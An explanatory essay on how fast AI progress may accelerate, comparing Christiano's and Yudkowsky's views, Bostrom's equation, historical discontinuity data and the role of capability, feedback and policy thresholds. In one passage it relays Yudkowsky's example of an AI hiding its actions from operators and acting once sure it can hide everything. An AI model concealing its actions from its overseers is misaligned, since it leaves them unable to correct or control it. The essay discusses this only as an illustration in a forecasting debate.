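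Christiano's main reply is that chimpanzees were not under much evolutionary pressure to make technology, do science or build up a culture, so there could easily have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three. Once those abilities began to affect survival, evolution could improve them quickly. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, however, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find simple improvements like these early, and progress should be smoother.

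Yudkowsky answered that generality is what matters. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power stations. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he didn't think it followed that AI with nearly all the depth of human intelligence in most fields would come before AI with all of it.

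Christiano seems to have the stronger argument. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that there is no evidence that evolution selected steadily for intelligence, which the opposing argument needs. It also warns against being too confident of the opposite conclusion, because even if intelligence evolved gradually, engineers may not develop it the same way. Today's systems don't fit the idea of a last gear very well, because they already do much of the work of AI research while lacking some of the abilities of experienced people. There could still be a missing part that would make them far more powerful, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives us little reason to expect one.

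The last-gear argument requires a capability threshold, because its central claim is that one exists. But the threshold doesn't have to be at human level, and AI doesn't have to improve itself. The case from recursive self-improvement could also hold without a last gear.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom combines self-improvement with the work that people do. *Superintelligence 6* gives his equation for the progress of an AI system as:

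rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given increase in the system's intelligence takes. The equation is true by definition, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on how these two quantities change.

Recalcitrance depends on the method of improvement. Bostrom considers it high for organisations, since people put huge effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. It could be very low for AI algorithms if everything is ready except for one key insight. AI could also improve easily by reading what people have already written or by getting more hardware. He expects optimisation power to rise, first because human-level AI will attract interest and money, and then because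 the AI will do more of the work itself.

The reading-group guide reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance will stay the same or fall.
2. The effort that goes into AI research will rise.
3. This will either cause explosive growth or soon bring the system to crossover, where most of the effort behind its improvement is its own.
4. After crossover, the effort will rise ever faster as the AI becomes more capable.
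5. Recalcitrance won't rise much before the AI is superintelligent.

According to the guide, the most controversial step is the one from rising effort to explosive growth or crossover. Efforts to develop particular technologies often increase without leading to either. For example, funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of progress plotted in the guide hardly responded.

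Crossover could also be a long way off even for a project whose improvements speed up its own work. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google's next improvement comes very slightly sooner. To get close to crossover, Google would have to improve almost everything its staff depend on.

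### Testing the crossover

Bostrom's graph of a takeoff shows two changes of pace, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out. Growth speeds up when AI reaches human level and again at crossover. We can test whether his equation predicts the change at crossover by writing it as:

dI/dt = (H + I)/R

Here H is human effort, I is the AI system's own contribution in the same units, and R is recalcitrance. If H and R are constant, total effort H + I rises by the same amount as I, so it always grows at the rate 1/R. Crossover happens when I equals H, but the growth rate doesn't depend on which of them is larger.

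In the table, H is 100 and R is about 2.9 years, which makes total effort double every two years.

| Year | Human effort | AI's contribution | Total effort | Growth in total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 41 | 141 | 41% |
| 2 (crossover) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 41% |
| 3 | 100 | 183 | 283 | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 41% |

The total grows by 41 per cent every year, before and after crossover. The AI's own contribution grows by 141 per cent in the second year, 83 per cent in the third and 64 per cent in the fourth. Its percentage growth slows because the help it gets from people is largest, relative to its size, early on. If human effort also grew, total effort would grow fastest at the start, when people do most of the work, so the growth rate would still not jump at crossover.

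Progress accelerates if R falls as total effort rises. Suppose R halves whenever total effort doubles. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so total effort reaches infinity after four years. This growth is super-exponential, and singular in Ord's sense. Crossover comes at the end of the first doubling, but progress had been accelerating for two years by then, and the curve has no break at that point. If R instead doubles whenever total effort doubles, growth is linear throughout.

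How much a project relies on itself affects how abruptly it grows. *Superintelligence 6* compares a project that supplies all its own inputs with one that gets most of its help from the world. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and at the same growth rate, but the self-reliant project explodes much sooner. When each project doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 of the world's size, the self-reliant one's inputs also double, while the other's, which include the world's, rise only about 9 per cent, from 1.1 to 1.2. But the AI's share of the work rises gradually, and passing half has no special effect.

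Crossover depends on the amount of human effort, so it isn't a level of ability either. If the human effort in the table were 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would need to contribute ten times as much to reach crossover. The same system could therefore be past crossover in a small laboratory and well short of it in a large company.

The more important question is whether recalcitrance falls. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* looks at industries where costs fall as companies gain experience making a product. This is only limited evidence that improvement gets easier with effort, because production in many of these industries doubles in less time than costs take to halve, and some of the savings come from technological progress elsewhere. The essay calls the evidence for falling recalcitrance "ambiguous" and notes that in many cases the returns from improving a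 system diminish as the work goes on.

### Does Bostrom assume what he sets out to prove?

Critics of Bostrom have objected that his case for a fast takeoff is circular, because it works only if some important part of the process is already fast. For example, he suggests that the gap in intelligence between the least and most able people may be tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. AI would then have only a short distance to cover within the human range, but it could still cover that distance slowly. Similarly, an AI that can read quickly may soon learn everything on the internet, but this shows only that a finished system can learn quickly. Bostrom needs to show that researchers can design better systems quickly.

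Readers discussing the chapter under *Superintelligence 6* made a related point about Bostrom's easy sources of improvement. If more text and hardware would help, we should expect developers to use them long before AI reaches human level. Language models did learn from much of the public internet while they were still far less capable than people. Bostrom could reply that AI has to reach a certain level before it can use these resources well, but then he needs a separate argument for that threshold.

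The circularity objection works against Bostrom's claim that takeoff could last hours or days, because he doesn't derive those times from measured values of effort or recalcitrance. It works less well against his broader claim that AI will improve faster once it can do much of the research, because we can expect a large increase in research effort to speed up research without assuming a fast takeoff.

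Bostrom uses human-level AI in two ways. He times the takeoff from that point, which is only a choice about what to measure, and he expects investment to increase there and recalcitrance perhaps to fall. Only the second use requires a capability threshold, and only if those changes are sudden. If investment grows as AI gets more useful, and AI takes over more research as it improves, both changes can begin well before human level.

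*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* offers the best defence of both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They argue that once AI reaches human level at everything relevant, it can improve itself, and that this is sufficient for very rapid growth. That could be true even if growth also speeds up long before AI reaches that level. In the essay's example, a superhuman AI dropped into a world with no other AI would improve itself rapidly, but in our world many weaker systems would have accelerated research before it arrived.

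This defence still requires that returns not diminish too steeply above human level, but it no longer requires AI to suddenly gain the ability to improve itself. It also leaves the two sides with more in common than their labels suggest. Christiano has said that people working on AI safety broadly agree that progress will probably be very fast by the time AI reaches human level. He thinks they mainly disagree about what happens before then.

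## The case for a slow takeoff

Hanson and Christiano give different reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. Hanson argues that AI advances through many small innovations spread across many organisations, so no single project can get far ahead of the rest. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, people will build a slightly worse one and put it to use.

### Many small innovations

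Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario that Hanson doubts. A small team with tiny resources by world standards finds a big innovation in AI software, applies it to its own system and then improves very quickly. This could happen only if one innovation improved many abilities at once and rivals could not match it.

Hanson doubts that such an innovation exists, partly because of how he thinks minds work. In a conversation with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), he described the brain as a collection of many different modules, several of which may contribute to a single task. The more modules there are, the less it helps to improve one of them. If a task passes through two modules that take equal time, making one instantaneous doubles the speed of the whole task. With ten such modules, it increases the speed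 by only 11 per cent. Hanson added that economies, ecosystems and large pieces of software also tend to improve through many small changes to details.

His essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) turns this into an argument about probability. Very lumpy advances are rare. So are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should be rarer still. He gave a probability of much less than 1 per cent to a scenario that requires all three and also a radical change in the AI's goals that its owners don't notice.

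The three features may well go together, though, so we can't multiply three small probabilities. An innovation that improved every ability at once would probably look lumpy, and its owner would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Yudkowsky also thinks that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would need separate systems for separate fields. Language models do learn many abilities from one training process, which counts against the argument from modules.

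But several projects can use the same general technique. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a model from a third company, Harmonic, solved those five too. Hanson seems to have been more accurate about how widely progress spreads than about how many separate parts a capable AI needs.

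### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defends the slow view on the grounds that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expects weaker systems to transform the economy first, with growth reaching about 50 per cent a year before it reaches 100 per cent.

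Competition leads people to use a worse version of an AI before a better one exists. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argued that years before an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, there would be one that could do so in a month, so the earlier system would be the one to take off.

He answers several arguments for a jump. If a powerful AI can improve itself, he argues, a worse one can too, only more slowly. If developers get a sudden gain by scaling up a trained model, someone will have scaled up a worse model first. Other arguments depend on a "secret sauce" that makes AI work, and he sees no particular reason to expect one.

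Christiano also suggests estimating the speed of takeoff from how long AI takes to become twice as useful. At some point, AI will contribute as much to research as people do. If it has been improving smoothly, it will be improving at that point about as fast as it was just before. In 2021 he guessed a doubling time of about a year, not weeks. Yudkowsky's view requires AI to be improving far faster than that when it overtakes people, and Christiano asked why it wouldn't have overtaken them earlier, when it was improving more slowly.

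He applied the same reasoning to coding assistants, which he expected to start out poor, improve in small steps and speed up programming a lot before the most powerful AI arrived. The steady rise in AI-written code at Anthropic fits this forecast. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two.

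Christiano thinks investment matters because big jumps happen mostly where few people have been trying. He attributes AlphaGo's sharp improvement on earlier Go programs to a large laboratory, DeepMind, taking over from individual programmers. He expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it can transform the world, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

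He allows for one important exception. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. A ban on automated research could therefore cause a jump if governments later lifted it.

### How often technology has jumped

Christiano says the basic argument for slow takeoff has a great historical track record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at how often technology has progressed abruptly. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

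The researchers used Katja Grace's method, which measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They counted a jump of more than 10 years as a discontinuity and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

They found 63 events that caused discontinuities, ten of which caused large and robust ones:

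| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
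| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 (1987) | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

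Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. This is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted big discontinuities in 12 of a different sample of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and warned that even this may be too high.

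*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large and robust jump in any year, or roughly 1 per cent in a decade. But such jumps made up about 14 per cent of the average trend's progress. The second figure is more useful for AI, which may make as much progress in a few years as other technologies made in centuries. It suggests that a given level of ability has perhaps a one-in-seven chance of arriving in a large jump, and less if we correct for the choice of trends.

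The pattern of discontinuities gives Christiano some support. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts counted no large discontinuity in the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product served its main purpose. People put most of their effort into that purpose, so we would expect this if effort makes progress smoother, though six trends is a small sample. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years of progress.

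Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

### Smooth progress with abrupt effects

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aircraft, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have made the crossing. By the time an aircraft did cross, in 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement had made it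 around four times as fast as the fastest liner.

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano in 2021 was that AI could have abrupt effects. An AI built on 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one won't necessarily have 95 per cent of its ability, and even 95 per cent of its ability may not bring 10 per cent of its impact. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower than the final one. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait, but one that is certain it can hide everything may act, so a small gain in ability would cause a large change in behaviour.

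He made a similar point about feedback, using the neutron multiplication factor from Fermi's pile. He said behaviour differs hugely between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a neutron population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size at 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001.

That is correct, but the arithmetic also supports Christiano's view. Below the threshold, one neutron and all its descendants add up to 10 neutrons on average if the factor is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. So a pile can produce far more neutrons from each one it starts with before it can sustain a chain reaction. Even above the threshold, growth is slow if each round takes a long time, as it did in Fermi's pile because of delayed neutrons.

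Christiano argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander sides with Christiano here. AI coding tools already help researchers a little, so Yudkowsky has to assume that further progress will add almost no help for a long time and then suddenly produce superintelligence. Alexander thinks this more specific prediction needs its own evidence.

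#### Effects that regulation delays

Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI will noticeably affect the economy, however good it is. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time is spent getting permission to use it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. In his view, a company might develop the technology for a true self-driving car, and that same technology might end the world before the car is approved.

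Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments might block this, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that governments can all make the same choice without coordinating, as the whole developed world does in rejecting open borders.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI's abilities could grow gradually. Companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for a regulator to approve a product, so its effects may appear there first.

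#### Trends chosen afterwards

Yudkowsky expects that after any takeoff, however sudden, people will be able to find earlier systems that seem to lead up to it. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. Someone could later draw a steady trend through both years.

How far ahead of its time the *Great Eastern* was depends heavily on which growth curve we assume for ships. It was about 400 years early if we assume exponential growth. But naval ships were growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size within a couple of decades, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

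The same problem arises with language models. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have known from the trend at what score a model would become useful. Christiano offered advance predictions about revenue, jobs or any benchmark in use, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if he thought these were the wrong measures. Such predictions avoid the problem of hindsight, but we still can't tell from them which test score goes with a dangerous ability.

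Yudkowsky objects to the argument from investment because the money may go to the wrong place. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small team builds the decisive prototype "off to one side". Christiano doubts this. He expects a technique that helps with general problem-solving to help with everything else people do with AI, so he thinks companies should already be investing in it.

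### The mathematics bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a forecast they disagreed on that would resolve before the end of the world. They eventually chose whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano records his own probability as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 per cent, which he later treated as exactly 16. Christiano gave only a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

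Both therefore thought a gold medal unlikely. Because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability Christiano had, Christiano said that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, doubling his standing relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative standing would rise by about a tenth, since he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky 84 per cent. A reader objected that doubling was far too much when neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less.

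Yudkowsky won. The Google and OpenAI models each solved five problems in 2025, just enough for gold, and a comment under Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule, so his more confident prediction held in that contest.

The contest also had an unusual mix of problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American competition that year. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable, since each had to get complete proofs right in a single submission, but that the medals did not show a new kind of ability. With a more typical set of problems, the same models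 might have missed gold.

Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the slow, smooth growth of models. He planned to raise it somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend. The result is evidence that Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will transform the economy gradually.

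### Continuity and speed

Christiano's case depends on the assumptions that AI's abilities improve continuously, that slightly weaker abilities are nearly as useful, and that people will have invested heavily in the relevant technology before it becomes decisive. Each can fail on its own. Aircraft improved continuously before 1919 but were no use for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until they could fly far enough. Christiano himself says AlphaGo was a leap because nobody had previously put much effort into Go programs.

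None of these assumptions involves human-level AI or any other capability threshold. Christiano only has to claim that whatever AI can do at one time, it could do slightly less well earlier, and that people were already using that earlier AI. Acceleration can then start with the first tools that save researchers a little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes such a progression, in which early AI speeds up research slightly, later AI speeds it up more, and near-human AI does the vast majority of the work. Full automation need not cause a jump either. Alexander notes that before a breakthrough requires no human labour, it will require a thousandth of an hour, and removing that last fraction won't make much difference.

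Continuous progress can be fast or slow. Christiano described AI progress whose doubling times might shrink from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If that pattern continued, ten doublings would make AI about 1,000 times better in just under two years, with no jump at any point. If the first doubling took 12 days instead of 12 months, the curve would have the same shape and the ten doublings would take about 24 days. In both cases a slightly worse system comes before each better one, but only the slower case leaves time for companies to sell the worse system, competitors to copy it and governments to respond. Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff therefore depends on his estimate that AI takes about a year to become twice as useful, and researchers have to measure how long that doubling takes.

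## What a capability threshold is, and who assumes one

People who argue about takeoff use the word "threshold" for three things. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as doing every task in AI research as well as people can. A feedback threshold is the strength of feedback above which AI progress keeps accelerating even if human labour and compute stay fixed. A policy threshold is a criterion that a government or company sets in advance for when it will act.

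The same document can use more than one of these kinds of threshold. Chan and colleagues point out that the main analysis in the literature covers what would happen after full automation of AI research, which is a capability threshold. They also write that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, meaning a feedback threshold. AI progress could cross either one first.

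### Ability, feedback and policy

The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, defines one capability level unusually precisely. A "superhuman coder" does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as people, and a company could run 30 copies of it for every human researcher on 5 per cent of its compute. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth doing. The milestone depends on compute as well as ability, so a company that bought more chips could reach it sooner with the same model.

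A feedback threshold depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up further AI research, rather than on any particular ability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a reproduction number similar to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor. To calculate it, we estimate how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity, multiply that by the fraction of the gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and divide by how much harder the improvement has made further research. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

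Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10 per cent, but only half of that gain is realised. If further research has become 4 per cent harder, the ratio of realised gain to added difficulty is 5/4, or 1.25. If it has become 8 per cent harder, the ratio is about 0.6, even though the AI is equally capable.

A feedback threshold differs from a level of ability in two other ways. AI doesn't normally lose an ability once it has it, but the reproduction number can fall back below 1 as good ideas run out. An industry can also cross the threshold when no single company has. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other. Each company's reproduction number is only 0.7 on its own, but the combined number is 1.1, so no test of either company's model would show that the industry had crossed the threshold.

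Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how far AI is from their feedback threshold. They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and think this figure has been rising. Their threshold is for the gain from each point, so it doesn't require AI to reach any particular score.

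Policy thresholds differ from the other kinds because people choose them. Sarma and colleagues suggest governments should revise plans that assume slow AI progress if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. There is no reason to think anything special happens between 49 and 51 per cent. Such a threshold is useful if officials can tell when AI has crossed it and still have time to respond. Some AI companies have set their own thresholds in their safety policies.

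### Forecasts that start from a level

Many forecasts of takeoff are about what will happen after AI reaches some level of capability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition is met once such machines are feasible to build, even if no one uses them.

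They then asked how likely it was that technological progress would be explosively faster two years and thirty years after that point. The median answers were 20 per cent and 80 per cent, the same as in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Because the question covers only the period after high-level machine intelligence, these answers don't measure how much acceleration the respondents expected before it.

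The survey also included a version of the intelligence explosion argument that starts slightly earlier, when AI does "nearly all" research and development. According to this argument, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) considers a narrower level of capability, at which a leading AI model can train its own successor without people. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a model will reach this level by the end of 2028 and about 30 per cent for 2027, and he doesn't expect it in 2026. He expects this delay mainly because AI research sometimes needs creative, unorthodox ideas, which he thinks AI hasn't yet produced in a major way. If no such model exists by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods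 have some fundamental deficiency.

This forecast doesn't specify how fast progress would be afterwards. Clark thinks most AI research is unglamorous engineering, so even uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than AI that has new ideas. AI could therefore pass his threshold without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Full automation of AI research has also become a focus of political debate. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They said the companies were close to automating it fully. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but considered the size of the resulting acceleration much less well understood. Evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated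 doesn't settle how automation will affect its pace.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 17 of its interviewees described a similar, gradual path to full automation. In their accounts, AI first makes researchers faster while human oversight limits the gains, then handles parts of projects alone, and finally runs whole research cycles.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 experts interviewed said automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. This is stronger than the original wording, in which all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. The experts differed widely over when it would happen and how quickly.

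### A forecast without a level

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked directly about acceleration. The participants were 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines growth in actual compute with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would triple the pace of progress. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have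 to grow a thousandfold a year.

The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Neither group had to decide when, or whether, AI would reach human level. One drawback of the question is that it counts acceleration from any source. A huge increase in spending on chips could triple the pace without any help from AI, though both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute unlikely.

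METR brought up capability levels only when it asked how certain test results would change the forecasts. Supposing that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. Supposing that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

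These participants used levels of ability as evidence about acceleration, which makes sense even if acceleration doesn't begin at any of those levels. The exact medians aren't very informative with so few participants, and METR warns that some are fragile because answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

### Problems with presupposing a level

An analysis that starts at a given capability level leaves out the speedup AI already gives AI research below that level. Clark himself writes, more than two years before the date he gives for full automation, that AI is "massively speeding up the humans" who develop it. In a scenario that Ord finds plausible, most of the acceleration happens before full automation. As AI does more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once AI does everything and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth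 settles at a high but steady rate. If this is right, full automation comes near the end of the acceleration, and an analysis that starts there would miss most of it.

AI's abilities are also uneven, so there may be no single date on which it crosses the threshold. Clark reports that in December 2025 an AI system scored 95.5 per cent on a test of reproducing the results of published papers. On another test, AI systems had to improve small language models by training them further. By April 2026, the best systems scored between 25 and 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human researchers had trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test of research engineering on which AI did better than people on two-hour tasks but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones.

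AI's measured ability can differ greatly between kinds of task. A common measure is its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on a class of software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's standard set. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that time horizons on METR's tasks have doubled every four to seven months. A 20-fold gap is a little over four doublings, so if both horizons grow at that pace, AI will reach a one-month horizon on the easily checked tasks about one and a half to two and a half years before it does on the standard ones. Anyone forecasting when AI will be able to do "a month of research work" therefore has to choose which kind of task to measure.

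Even experts give inconsistent answers about when AI will reach a given capability level. Grace and colleagues asked about both high-level machine intelligence and "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Some respondents may have assumed that occupations involve more physical work, or that full automation requires companies to adopt the machines. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

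If we try to avoid these difficulties by defining the threshold as whatever level of ability starts the acceleration, the claim that acceleration starts at the threshold becomes true by definition. If progress takes off next year, AI must have reached the threshold, and if it doesn't, AI must still be below it. No result could count against the claim, and it can't help us predict anything. High-level machine intelligence and the superhuman coder don't have this problem, because we could in principle test for either without knowing how fast AI was progressing.

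A similar charge applies to feedback thresholds. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration is self-sustaining when a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency improve more than 1 per cent faster, with outside inputs fixed. This is another way to say that the growth rate is rising. The condition becomes informative when they split it into three parts that researchers can measure separately: the gain in efficiency from more research effort, the gain in research effort from better AI, and the gain in AI's capabilities from greater efficiency. Estimates of these gains could turn out to be wrong, so a forecast based on them has some content.

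### The last human tasks

The strongest argument for a capability threshold is that the work AI can't do may limit overall progress. If AI does 90 per cent of a project instantly and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their usual pace, the project can go at most ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for computers that split a job between many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, and treats the parts of a job that need new human thinking as the parts that extra agents can't speed up.

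The law is:

speed = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI does, measured by how long people would take to do it, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. People still need 1 − f of the original time, and AI needs f/s of it. The table shows a project that would take people 100 days, with s = 100.

| Share of work AI does | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed |
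|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.099 | 91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Automating the last 1 per cent of the work adds about as much speed as automating the first 99 per cent, which makes full automation look special. It also looks special because improvements in AI feed back into research much more strongly when people have little left to do. Suppose a better model works 200 times as fast as people instead of 100. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the project goes only 4 per cent faster, because people were already taking up most of the time. It goes 33 per cent faster if AI does 99 per cent, and twice as fast if AI does all of it.

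But the strength of the feedback also rises continuously, without a sudden change at 100 per cent, and how abrupt the rise looks depends on how fast f increases. Suppose AI's share of the work rises from 90 to 100 per cent by one percentage point a year. The speed rises from 9.2 to 50 over nine years and then doubles in the tenth. If AI makes the same progress in a month, research becomes about 11 times faster within that month, and people outside the company may well see a jump.

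The rise could also slow towards the end, because the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. If the share left to people starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the speed goes from 9.2 to 17, 29, 45 and 62. It rises by 83 per cent in the first year but only 38 per cent in the fourth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise assumes that people's share shrinks without ever reaching zero, and still finds that self-sustaining acceleration is possible.

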